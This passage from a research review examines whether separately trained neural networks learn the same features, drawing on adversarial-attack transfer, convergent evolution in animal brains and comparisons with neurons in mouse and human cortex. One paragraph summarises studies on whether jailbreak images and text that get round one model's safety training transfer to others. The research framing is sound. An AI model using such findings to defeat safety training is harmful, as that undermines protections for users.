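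Robust networks therefore seem to have similar representations just before the output but to use them differently. This supports the idea that features converge under a strong constraint. The contravariance principle would predict such convergence, because classifying images under attack is harder than classifying them normally. The result doesn't show that the circuits computing those features are similar, and it may be weak evidence about the ordinary networks people use.

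Some researchers think it does apply to ordinary networks. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. *Uncovering Universal Features* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that a single slightly robust network could therefore help explain the features of every non-robust network trained on similar data. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples made for adversarially trained networks fooled other networks more often than those made for standard networks. It attributes this to general features that many networks use. Its evidence is that the pixels that mattered most to robust networks tended to form meaningful parts of the picture. This explanation fits the data, but maps of important pixels can't establish that two networks have the same internal features.

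### Transfer and similar representations

If transfer depended on similar representations, a similarity score should predict it. Klause and Bunzel compared many convolutional networks by CKA and found scores between 0.32 and 0.57. A decision tree predicted the success of some types of transferred attacks with a reported accuracy of over 90%, but the results varied considerably between subsets of the data. The narrow range of scores makes any relationship hard to measure, and the scores are not corrected for chance.

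*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) measured the similarity of 69 architectures by how well adversarial inputs made for one model transferred to another. Changing the architecture affected transfer more than changing the starting weights or training settings did. This is compatible with strong universality among similarly trained networks, but a shared architecture could also align two networks' gradients without giving them the same learned features.

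*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows why adversarial transfer can't settle whether two networks represent inputs the same way. Suppose network A has a layer with two values, h₁ and h₂, and outputs h₁. Network B stores the same values in the opposite order and outputs the second, which is also h₁. The networks give the same output for every image, so every adversarial image transfers perfectly. But adding 1 to the first value in each network's layer raises A's output by 1 and leaves B's unchanged.

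Gupta and colleagues prove a more general version in which B's layer is a random rotation of A's. The best small change to A's layer is equally likely to raise or lower B's output, and the average size of its effect on B is about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on A, where H is the layer's width. For a width of 512, that is about 3.5%.

One experiment used ten image classifiers that had the same design and differed only in random seed. Adversarial changes to the images worked nearly as well on new networks as on the original ones. Changes to hidden layers hardly transferred, except occasionally in the first layer, where the networks may have diverged less.

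The failures in hidden layers are weak evidence against universality. In the two-value example, B has the same features as A in a different order, and the change still fails to transfer. Image attacks that transfer don't show that the internals match either, since their success depends only on what the networks compute from their inputs. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem would imply matching neurons if two minimal networks agreed on every possible input, but an attack that fools a second network half the time shows much less agreement than that.

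Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) and Rando and colleagues (2024) found that images designed to get around the safety training of one vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, generally didn't work on others. This surprised researchers, but it may be because attacks on inputs transfer between models more readily than attacks on internal representations. In chat models, researchers have found that some text jailbreaks (inputs that get around safety training) transfer, while attacks on internal representations mostly don't unless the two models' representations are closely aligned. Gupta and colleagues argue that vision-language models translate a picture into the internal space of a language model, so changing the picture is more like changing a hidden layer than changing the text. In their own tests, image attacks did transfer between models with sufficiently similar representations.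 Their explanation is plausible but partly after the fact, since a picture is as much an input to these models as text is.

### Copied outputs and a better test

Two models may also share weaknesses because one learned to reproduce the other's answers and copied its mistakes, or because both learned from a third model. Universality is a claim about separately trained networks, so attacks that transfer between models linked in this way aren't evidence for it. Models built on the same earlier model raise a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues saw some signs that text attacks transferred better between vision-language models that shared a language model.

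Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment involves this kind of copying, because the new network learned from images that the first network had effectively labelled. The new network's accuracy on real photographs shows that the copied patterns are useful, but not that it would have found them on its own. Their comparison of five architectures is stronger evidence on that point, because they measured transfer to networks trained in the ordinary way.

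A better test of shared features would use two networks that have no training images in common and have never learned from each other's outputs. Researchers could use ordinary photographs to find the rotation that best aligns a hidden layer in the two networks, then change one feature in the first network and apply the rotated change to the second. If the second network's answers changed in the same way, and much more than with a rotation fitted to shuffled photographs, both networks would probably have the feature and use it for the same purpose. If changes to the photographs transferred but changes to the feature did not, the networks might share only a sensitivity to the same patterns of pixels.

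## Convergent evolution and inherited brain structure as analogies

Two models built on the same earlier model may share features only because both inherited them. Biologists face the same problem when two species share a trait, because the species may have inherited it from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. Biologists' findings are relevant to the universality hypothesis because Bereska and Gavves extend it to brains and cite similarities between species as evidence for its strong version.

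### Inherited and independent likeness

Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. Human arms and bat wings have the same arrangement of bones because both descend from the same ancestral limb. Convergent evolution is similarity that arose separately. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) notes that birds, bats and insects each evolved flight on their own. Bird and bat wings are examples of both, because the two groups inherited their forelimbs from a common ancestor but evolved wings separately.

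A third possibility is deep homology, in which separately evolved organs reuse inherited genes. The gene *Distal-less* helps build spots on butterfly wings, the limbs of four-legged animals and the tube feet of starfish and their relatives. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* explains that the gene is older than all three structures and that each lineage began using it independently.

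*Developmental Principles* lists three possible explanations for similar structures in two distant species. The species may have inherited the relevant genes, in which case the convergence is an illusion. They may have evolved the same mechanism independently, which the paper considers inherently unlikely. Or they may have evolved different mechanisms that produce a similar result, which it calls genuine convergent evolution. Strong universality predicts the second for networks trained in similar ways. The third could support weak universality, but only if the mechanisms share more than their results.

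### What counts as ancestry in a network

Two training runs that differ only in seed have no common ancestor, because each starts from its own random weights. They share their data, architecture and optimizer. Shared data are like a shared environment, so agreement that comes from the data is a kind of convergence. The architecture is harder to classify because, like inherited genes, it limits what can develop. If two convolutional networks detect curves at every position in a picture, their convolutional design explains why they do so at every position, and only the curve detection itself needs another explanation.

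Models fine-tuned from one base model (trained further from the same weights) have a common ancestor. If two such models contain induction heads, the base model very probably contained them too. Ten such models are therefore little better evidence than one that separate training produces induction heads. Differences between fine-tuned models are more informative, because they show what further training can change. A feature that two fine-tuned models share but their base model lacked would be a case of convergence, though weaker evidence for universality than the same feature in two models with no common starting point.

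### Camera eyes

Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a retina. Their last common ancestor had no eye that could form an image, according to *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* (2025), so the overall design evolved at least twice.

The retinas are quite different. In octopuses and their relatives, light reaches the light-sensitive cells directly, while in vertebrates it first passes through several layers of other cells. The vertebrate retina also contains neurons that process the signal before it goes to the brain, while the retina of a squid or octopus has only one type of light-sensitive cell and some supporting cells. *Transcriptome Analysis of Nautilus and Pygmy Squid Developing Eye* describes a further difference in the light-sensitive cells themselves, which have tiny finger-like projections in invertebrates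 and stacked discs in vertebrates.

However, some of the genes are the same. *Pax6* helps control eye development in many animals. *Primer and interviews* describes an experiment by Halder and colleagues in which activating the mouse version of the gene in the wrong tissue of a fly produced extra fly eye units, so the gene seems to start eye development without specifying which kind of eye to build.

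Evidence of this sort changed how biologists count independent origins. *The new biology* describes an influential 1977 paper which concluded that light-sensitive cells had evolved essentially from scratch 40 to 65 times. Later work found that many of the genes were shared, and *The new biology* concludes that some parts of eyes are homologous across all eyes and some are not. *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling* cites an estimate that about 67% of the genes expressed in both kinds of camera eye date back to the common ancestor. That figure needs a baseline for comparison, because many genes do routine work in every cell and the share might also be high for two organs with different functions, such as an octopus's eye and a human liver.

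The convergence in this case is mostly optical, and the circuits behind the lens differ. If it supports universality at all, it does so only for the general method of focusing light and detecting where it falls.

### Motion detection

Detecting motion is a better comparison because it requires a neural computation. A single light-sensitive cell can't detect which way something is moving, so a circuit has to compare signals from at least two neighbouring cells over time. *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* describes two classic models of how this could work.

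The Hassenstein–Reichardt model delays one of the two signals, then multiplies them. If a spot of light takes 20 milliseconds to move from A to B, and the circuit delays A's signal by 20 milliseconds, the two signals arrive together and their product is large. If the spot moves from B to A at the same speed, B's signal arrives at 0 milliseconds and A's at 40, so the product is close to zero.

The Barlow–Levick model, first proposed for the rabbit retina, instead cancels the response to motion in the wrong direction. Suppose A excites the circuit and B suppresses it after a delay of 20 milliseconds. When the spot moves from B to A, the excitation and the suppression coincide and the response disappears. When it moves from A to B, the suppression arrives too late to cancel the response.

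The fly's T4 neurons combine the first and second methods, so the two don't divide neatly between insects and mammals. Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019) explain in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion* that T4 neurons respond to brightening and T5 neurons to darkening, and that each type has four subtypes for the four main directions. In mammals, the computation centres on starburst amacrine cells in the retina. *The physiological basis for contrast opponency in motion computation in Drosophila* describes the computations in flies and vertebrates as apparently similar, despite the different cells.

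This resembles weak universality. Both groups have neurons that represent the direction of motion, and both seem to compute it by comparing neighbouring signals over time, but with different circuits. Much of that similarity follows from the problem, since no circuit could detect direction without comparing different places at different times. The more interesting question is whether there is more than one workable way to make the comparison.

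*Machine learning discovers numerous new computational principles supporting elementary motion detection* (2026) reports a search through small feedforward networks that found a large number of ways to compute the direction of motion. Some resembled the two classic models. Many others have never been found in living tissue, either because they never evolved or because nobody has looked for them. If only a few of the possible circuits evolved, something other than the task must have narrowed the choice, possibly ancestry or the properties of living cells.

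Inherited circuits can also differ between species. *The vertebrate retina* reports signs of starburst cells in all vertebrates, which suggests that mice and rabbits inherited them. But rabbits have larger eyes, so the image of the same moving object crosses their retinas at a different speed. The connections to the starburst cells are spatially arranged to suit the speed in each species. Species with a common ancestor can therefore have different wiring, just as models fine-tuned from the same base model can have different weights.

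### Sound localisation

Barn owls and mammals both locate a sound partly by comparing when it reaches each ear. If the ears are 17 centimetres apart, a sound from directly to one side reaches the nearer ear about half a millisecond before the other.

In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure this difference. It contains a row of neurons that receive signals from both ears along paths of different lengths. Each neuron responds most when its two signals arrive together. If a sound reaches the right ear 0.1 milliseconds early, the most active neuron is the one whose path from the right ear takes 0.1 milliseconds longer. The position of the most active neuron therefore indicates the direction of the sound.

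Barn owls appear to have a circuit very like this. Small mammals such as gerbils seem instead to have neurons that each respond to a wide range of time differences. Many of these neurons respond most strongly to differences larger than the animal's head could produce. No single neuron would then represent a particular direction, but the brain could work out the direction by comparing total activity on its two sides. Researchers still disagree about the details in mammals, including how much precisely timed inhibition contributes.

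If the usual account is right, the features differ, because an owl's neuron represents a narrow range of directions while a gerbil's represents something closer to "left" or "right". Whether the algorithms also differ depends on the level of detail at which they are described, as with Clock and Pizza. Both animals compare arrival times using neurons that respond to coinciding signals, but they read the sound's direction from those neurons in different ways.

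### The bird pallium and the mammalian neocortex

The pallium is the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain. In mammals, most of it forms the neocortex, a sheet with six layers of neurons. Birds lack this sheet, and their pallium consists largely of clusters of neurons, including a region called the dorsal ventricular ridge. Crows can still use tools, and ravens can plan ahead.

Despite their different anatomy, birds and mammals both process sensory information in a three-stage circuit. One group of neurons receives input from the thalamus (a relay deeper in the brain), a second combines information, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. In the 1960s Harvey Karten noticed this resemblance and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their last common ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago. *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain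 circuits* calls this idea the equivalent cell hypothesis. Luis Puelles later found that the neocortex and the ridge grow from different parts of the embryo's pallium, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 tried to settle the matter. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues labelled neurons in chick embryos according to when they formed, and compared the sequence with those of mice and geckos. In the chick's ridge, the neurons that receive input from the thalamus form first. In the mouse cortex, other neurons form before them, and some of the neurons that combine information form last. A single precursor cell in a mouse can produce every type of excitatory neuron in the circuit, whereas a chick needs at least two kinds of precursor in different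 places. Geckos have two circuits, one that forms in the mouse's order and one that forms in the chick's.

They also compared which genes the neurons use. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of others, were very similar in chicks and mice, but the excitatory neurons that make up the three stages mostly were not. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast using cells from chickens, mice and reptiles, except that excitatory neurons in the hippocampal regions were also conserved. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues, 2025) compared stretches of DNA that control genes and again found inhibitory neurons highly similar. Excitatory neurons varied, with those in one part of the bird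 pallium most like those in the deep layers of the neocortex.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits probably converged, but this depends on their assumption that an inherited circuit would still develop in the inherited way. They support this assumption with the cerebellum, whose circuits form in the same order across these groups. They acknowledge that their methods can't rule out the possibility that the ancestor already had the three-stage circuit and only its development has changed since. Zaremba and colleagues' results also suggest some caution about judging neurons by where they start, because two regions of the bird pallium that begin in different places come to use many of the same genes late in development.

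Other researchers disagreed about how to interpret the results. Maria Tosches, who studies brain evolution at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thought the findings fitted Karten's ideas better.

If the circuits did converge, they fit weak universality well, because the three-stage layout recurs while the neurons that form it differ. The inhibitory neurons are the closest match between birds and mammals, but they seem to be inherited, so their similarity isn't evidence of convergence. The studies also provide little evidence about features, because they classified neurons mainly by genes and development, which doesn't establish what each neuron represents.

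### One rhythm from many circuits

Neural circuits can also differ within a species. In crabs and lobsters, three kinds of neuron drive part of the stomach by firing in a repeating order called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with many combinations of settings and found that very different combinations could give nearly the same rhythm, an example of what biologists call degeneracy.

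*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a set of model circuits that all produced the rhythm in the same order and with similar timing, even though seven of their 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of the range the search allowed.

That doesn't mean each parameter can take any value. If the rhythm required one connection to be exactly twice as strong as another, strengths of 1 and 2, 2 and 4, or 3 and 6 would all work, but 1 and 6 would not. Both strengths could vary widely while their ratio stayed the same. The 2026 study had too few circuits to look for relations like this. Some parameters are also more tightly constrained than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) found that the rhythm withstands changes in the connections between cells better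 than changes in the cells' own electrical properties.

In network terms, these models have the same parts and the same possible connections but different weights. Like the two networks that drew the same skull, they show that matching output doesn't imply matching weights. This would count against strong universality if it defined circuits by their exact connection strengths. The models are much weaker evidence that circuits use different algorithms. Researchers also found these settings by searching for ones that worked, whereas a real crab's circuit has to develop, and development might reach only some of them.

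### From animals to artificial networks

Bereska and Gavves cite a 2023 essay by Jan Kirchner for the observation that different species have similar neural structures and functions. They treat this as evidence for strong universality but don't spell out the reasoning, which would have to go roughly like this:

1. Distantly related animals have similar neural structures that do similar jobs.
2. The best explanation is that those jobs have only a few good solutions.
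3. Artificial networks do some of the same jobs, such as recognising objects.
4. Artificial networks will therefore tend to find the same solutions, and so resemble one another.

Shared ancestry weakens the second premise. Tens of thousands of vertebrate species have camera eyes, but these eyes count as one origin because the species inherited the design. Even separate origins may not be fully independent if the lineages began with the same useful parts. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* (2026) explains that biologists often attribute deep homology to structures in a common ancestor that later served as building blocks. On that view, the resemblance comes partly from modifying inherited structures, so it is weaker evidence of how many good solutions exist.

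Physical constraints are a problem for the third premise. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues speculate that pallial circuits came to resemble each other because animals evolve under the same physical rules and the same pressure for efficiency. Brains have to save energy and fit their wiring inside a skull. Transformers have physical constraints too, but training doesn't usually penalise them for connecting distant neurons. If short wiring explains why two animals have similar circuits, artificial networks don't have that reason to share them. An argument from animals is more convincing when the likely cause also applies to networks, such as the statistics of natural images.

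The first premise may reflect a selection effect, because people tend to remember striking resemblances. The octopus eye is a standard example of convergence, but the nautilus, a relative of the octopus, has a pinhole eye with no lens, and flies have compound eyes. Octopuses can also solve puzzles with brain structures that look nothing like ours. Tosches thinks there are only limited ways to build an intelligent brain "at least within vertebrates", and calls the range of possibilities outside vertebrates "a wild west". A fairer count would start with a problem, such as detecting motion, and include every lineage that solved it independently, whether or not the solutions were alike.

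Even if all three premises held, the biological cases would support little more than weak universality, because none is a clear example of animals evolving the same detailed circuit twice. This isn't strong evidence against strong universality in networks, since birds and mammals differ far more than two training runs with different seeds. But it does make strong universality less plausible across different architectures, data and tasks, which *Zoom In* also included in the hypothesis.

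### Tests that biology suggests

Biology can suggest experiments, including some that are much easier to run on neural networks than on animals. But similarities between animals can't replace measurements of networks. For example, the share of GPT-2's neurons with close counterparts in separately trained copies doesn't depend on whether octopus and vertebrate eyes evolved convergently.

First, researchers should record each model's ancestry. If a survey covers twelve models built on three base models, its results are closer to three independent observations than to twelve. They should report the number of separate training runs and not count fine-tuned relatives as extra successes.

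The mouse gene that produced fly eyes is a reason to interpret experiments that transplant features between networks cautiously. A transplanted feature might trigger the right behaviour only because the second network already has its own circuit for that behaviour. The experiment would then show that both networks can use the same signal, but researchers would still have to compare the circuits that produce the signal and respond to it.

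Researchers can also control ancestry directly in networks. They could copy a network at several points in training, then train each pair of copies on differently ordered data. Pairs that split late would share nearly all their training history, while networks trained from different seeds would share none. If a feature matched equally well in both kinds of pair, common ancestry would not be needed to explain the match. If the match were much worse for pairs that split earlier, the feature would probably depend on accidents of early training, and finding it in many fine-tuned models would be weak evidence of universality.

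In a 2024 preprint on animal brains, Hecker and colleagues came close to testing universality in artificial networks. They trained five networks to identify cell types from DNA, two on mouse data, two on human data and one on chicken data. They then gave all five the same stretch of mouse DNA, which controls a gene in the brain's immune cells, and measured how much each position mattered to each network's prediction. The networks' scores had an average correlation of 0.45, and the positions that mattered most included sites that earlier experiments had confirmed. The networks had apparently learned some of the same features from different species. Because those species share an ancestor, the result is evidence that separate networks can find the same pattern when evolution has preserved it in their data.

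## Testing brains for features found in artificial networks

Curve detectors in a network are weak evidence of a link with biology, because neuroscientists already believed that brains had them. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed the harder test of first discovering a feature in an artificial network and then finding it in a brain. They wrote that such a finding would be "extremely strong evidence for the universality hypothesis". Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and gradual changes on the other, might be a candidate.

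Six years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reported neurons with a similar preference in the mouse primary visual cortex (V1), the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes.

### Recording, modelling and showing images back

The experiment took two days for each mouse:

1. An awake mouse saw 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second. A microscope recorded thousands of V1 neurons, using a protein that glows when a neuron is active.
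2. Overnight, the researchers trained small convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any photograph, and used them to synthesise images that should excite that neuron.
3. The next day, they showed these images to the same mouse and recorded the same neurons.

The predictions had a median correlation of 0.71 with the real responses, after allowing for noise in the recordings. The model therefore captured about half of the predictable variation (0.71² ≈ 0.5).

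For each neuron, the researchers first adjusted random noise until they had the image with the highest predicted response. They then made 20 copies of this image, added different noise to each, and adjusted all 20 to minimise

average of max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ × (smallest distance between any two images),

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image i, r* is the predicted response to the best image, and λ sets how much variety matters. The first term penalises images with a predicted response below 85% of the best. The second pushes the two most similar images apart. Whatever stays the same in all 20 images is what the neuron needs, and whatever varies is what it tolerates.

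Real neurons responded to these varied images 75% as strongly as to the best image, slightly below the predicted 85%. As a control, the researchers changed the best image in random directions, keeping the results closer to it than the varied images were. The neurons responded to these controls only 55% as strongly as to the varied images, so they were not simply responding to anything that resembled the best image.

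### Neurons with two-part preferences

For many neurons, one part of the 20 images always contained the same pattern in the same place, while the other part could contain any piece of a larger texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. When they showed the mice images with this structure, the neurons responded 86% as strongly as they did to the original varied images. Images made entirely of shifted texture produced 31% of the original response.

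They then used the model to study spatial frequency in 1,200 neurons, chosen at random from those with reliable, predictable responses. About 77% preferred finer detail in the variable part than in the fixed part, and 5% preferred the opposite. These percentages don't measure how many neurons are high-low frequency detectors, because a neuron can have the preference weakly and the researchers measured the two-part pattern on a continuous scale without a cutoff.

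With natural images, frequency had only a small effect. The median correlation between a neuron's predicted response and the frequency in its fixed part was −0.14, and the median for the variable part was 0.09. These correlations correspond to about 2% and 1% of the variation in predicted response.

A test with artificial images gave a clearer result. The researchers took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with stripes. The two sets of stripes differed in frequency, in angle, in both or in neither, with equal numbers of each type of image. In the model, 77.5% of neurons responded most strongly to an image in which the frequencies differed, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most simulated simple and complex cells, the two classic types of V1 neuron, responded best to uniform stripes.

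### How close the match is

Ding and colleagues say in their discussion that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks. The two are similar but differ in their details.

| | High-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 | Two-part neurons in mouse V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred image | Fine texture beside gradual changes | Usually finer detail in one part than in the other |
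| How common | 15 of the 256 neurons in one layer | About 77% of the sampled neurons have the frequency preference |
| Fine side | Fine texture in general | A particular texture, in any position |
| Coarse side | Gradual changes in general | A particular pattern in a particular place |
| Built from | Separate groups of high- and low-frequency neurons | Unknown |

The mouse neurons are more specific than high-low frequency detectors. Replacing a neuron's preferred texture with one preferred by another neuron cut its response to 74%, and putting random pieces of photographs in the fixed part cut it to 55%. The two parts also contribute unequally, whereas the two sides of a high-low frequency detector have nearly mirror-image weights. Masking the variable part of the best image cut the response to 33%, but masking the fixed part cut it only to 74%.

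The two systems may also differ in the share of neurons involved. If high-low frequency detectors are a specialised family in InceptionV1 but most mouse neurons have the corresponding preference, the mouse result may reflect a broad tendency of V1 rather than a matching cell type. Showing mice the images from *High-Low Frequency Detectors* would help to settle this. Those images put a high frequency beside a low one and vary the angle of the boundary and the ratio between the frequencies. If the two systems share the feature, some mouse neurons should respond to the change in frequency whatever the exact pattern, and their preferred angles should together cover the full circle.

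The study provides little evidence about shared circuits. The researchers analysed 706 connected pairs of neurons, using a dataset that combines recordings with a map of their connections. Neurons tended to tolerate more variation than the neurons that sent them signals. The difference was 0.16 on a scale where simulated simple cells score 0 and complex cells 1, compared with 0.14 for neurons that were close enough to connect but didn't. This doesn't show whether two-part neurons combine separate high- and low-frequency inputs, as the detectors in artificial networks do. The researchers hope that more complete maps will show how several inputs together produce the two-part pattern.

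The finding may not apply to other species either. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues contrast the complex patterns that mouse V1 neurons prefer with the Gabor-like patterns typical of primates.

### Whether the prediction came first

*Zoom In* made its suggestion in March 2020. Two years later, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, 2022) presented the mouse finding at a conference, describing it in terms of where a neuron tolerates shifts. The prediction was published before the result, but the study was designed to find out what kinds of variation V1 neurons tolerate, not to test the prediction.

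This has an advantage, since they had no obvious reason to favour images that looked like high-low frequency detectors. But it also means nobody had decided beforehand what would count as a match. A neuron that preferred two different textures, or two different angles, might also have reminded someone of a feature in a network. The two projects may not have been entirely separate. *Zoom In* thanks a Sophia Sanborn for discussing its connections with neuroscience, and the mouse paper has an author of the same name.

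Psychologists had reported in the 1980s that people often see the higher-frequency region of a picture as the object and the rest as background. This made it plausible, even before the prediction, that some visual neurons would respond to differences in frequency.

The preprint abstract of *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025) suggested that "universal visual representations" govern biological and artificial systems. The journal abstract omits this, and the published discussion says only that the feature "may be" common to both. The weaker claim seems about right. The result is good evidence that mouse V1 and image networks share a sensitivity to differences in frequency, but it falls short of the extremely strong evidence that Olah and colleagues had in mind.

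### Whether the model could create the resemblance

The researchers studied the neurons through a convolutional network, the kind of network in which high-low frequency detectors were first found. Such a network might represent these detectors easily, so it could make neurons that do something else look like high-low frequency detectors.

Several checks make this unlikely for the two-part structure. The model learned from the neurons' responses alone, so it didn't inherit features from an image classifier. When the researchers applied the same procedure to simulated simple and complex cells, it recovered the expected patterns and found almost no frequency preference. A different model architecture and a different method of synthesis produced similar images. Most importantly, real neurons responded to the images, and responded less when the researchers altered either part.

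The evidence for the frequency preference is weaker. The 77% figure and the tests with striped birds come from the model, and the simulated cells can't rule out a bias that appears only for more complicated neurons. Recording from mice while they look at the striped birds would test the preference directly.

### Concept cells and multimodal neurons

A better-known comparison goes the other way, from brains to networks. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in eight people with epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes there to find the source of the patients' seizures. Of 993 units (single neurons or small clusters), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to varied pictures of one particular person, landmark, animal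 or object. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman, and her written name.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) described similar neurons in CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. One neuron in its image network responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Other neurons responded to particular people, such as Donald Trump. The researchers identified the neurons from synthesised images and the pictures that activated them most. They also showed that written words could override the rest of an image. When they stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

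In both cases, single neurons respond to one subject across photographs, drawings and writing. But neither study shows how exclusively the neurons respond to that subject. A typical session with a patient began with about 90 pictures, so a neuron that seemed to respond only to Halle Berry might also have responded to dozens of people whose pictures the patient was never shown.

Concept cells and CLIP's neurons probably also have different functions. People with severe damage to the medial temporal lobe can often still recognise familiar things, which suggests that concept cells matter more for memory than for recognition. CLIP's neurons, by contrast, are part of the network that produces its answer. CLIP also learned from captions that name the people in photographs, so its training directly rewarded linking a face to a name. The resemblance is evidence that two very different systems can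 reach a similar feature, but not that they reach it in the same way. Goh and colleagues already knew about concept cells, so the resemblance was not a prediction.

### Shared dimensions and brain activity

Individual examples can't show whether brains generally resemble what networks have in common. To test this, researchers can score each dimension of a network on how well it matches other networks and on how well it matches a brain. If universality extends to brains, the two scores should be positively correlated.

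*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with varied architectures and training tasks to brain scans of people looking at photographs. The dimensions shared across networks were also the most similar to the brain. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its overall similarity to the brain. Mahner and colleagues similarly found a correlation between universality and the prediction of macaque recordings.

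The results call for caution, partly because some dimensions are easier than others to predict from any source. A dimension that separates indoor from outdoor scenes will probably match both networks and brains, while one that depends on a few pixels may match neither. Brain scans can also hide finer differences because each measurement averages over very many neurons. Fewer than ten dimensions were enough, which could mean that brains and networks share a small set of core dimensions, or that the comparison detects only broad distinctions.

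In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Hosseini, Casto and colleagues selected sentences and images on which models agreed or disagreed about which ones were similar, then measured how well the models matched people's brain activity. The models matched brain activity better for the stimuli on which they agreed. Because the researchers chose the stimuli in advance, the study tested a prediction, which held for both language and vision. The result could have a simpler cause if the two sets of stimuli differed in how reliably they activated the brain.

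Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 models and found that larger ones kept getting closer to human behaviour, while their match to neural recordings levelled off. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that alignment with primate vision has stalled, and in some cases declined, as networks have reached human accuracy. These studies count against the idea that better networks will automatically become more like brains. They are still compatible with Chen and Bonner's findings, because a network could keep its shared dimensions while adding others that brains lack.

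Feather, Leclerc and colleagues found large differences between artificial networks and human perception that ordinary brain comparisons miss. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), they synthesised images and sounds that produced nearly the same activations in a network as natural ones. People often couldn't recognise them. They did better with those that other networks also recognised, which again suggests that what networks share is closer to human perception than what is unique to each. But how well a network predicted brain activity had little to do with how recognisable its images were.

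### What agreement with brains adds

Two artificial networks may learn the same feature because they share an architecture, a training algorithm or a set of labels. Brains use noisy cells instead of exact arithmetic and probably don't learn by the procedure that trains artificial networks, and a mouse learns to see without sorting photographs into categories. Shared design choices are therefore less likely to explain a feature found in both a brain and an artificial network. The comparison isn't completely independent, though, because ideas about the visual cortex inspired the design of convolutional networks.

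Natural images remain a likely common cause of the agreement between brains and networks, as Mahner and colleagues also suggest. This is compatible with universality and may even explain it, but it limits how far the result extends. We shouldn't expect the same agreement for features of computer code or legal documents, which evolution didn't specifically prepare brains to process.

Predicting brain activity doesn't establish that the individual features match. Weighted sums of a network's neurons could predict the activity of brain cells perfectly even if no single neuron matched any cell, as can happen between two network layers that differ by a rotation. The brain might also compute the same features by entirely different steps.

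To show that a circuit is shared, researchers would have to intervene in both the network and the brain. In InceptionV1, they could remove the high-frequency inputs to a high-low frequency detector and check that it stops distinguishing fine texture from blur. In a mouse, they would need to identify and silence the cells that supply a two-part neuron with fine detail, then see whether the neuron changes in the same way.
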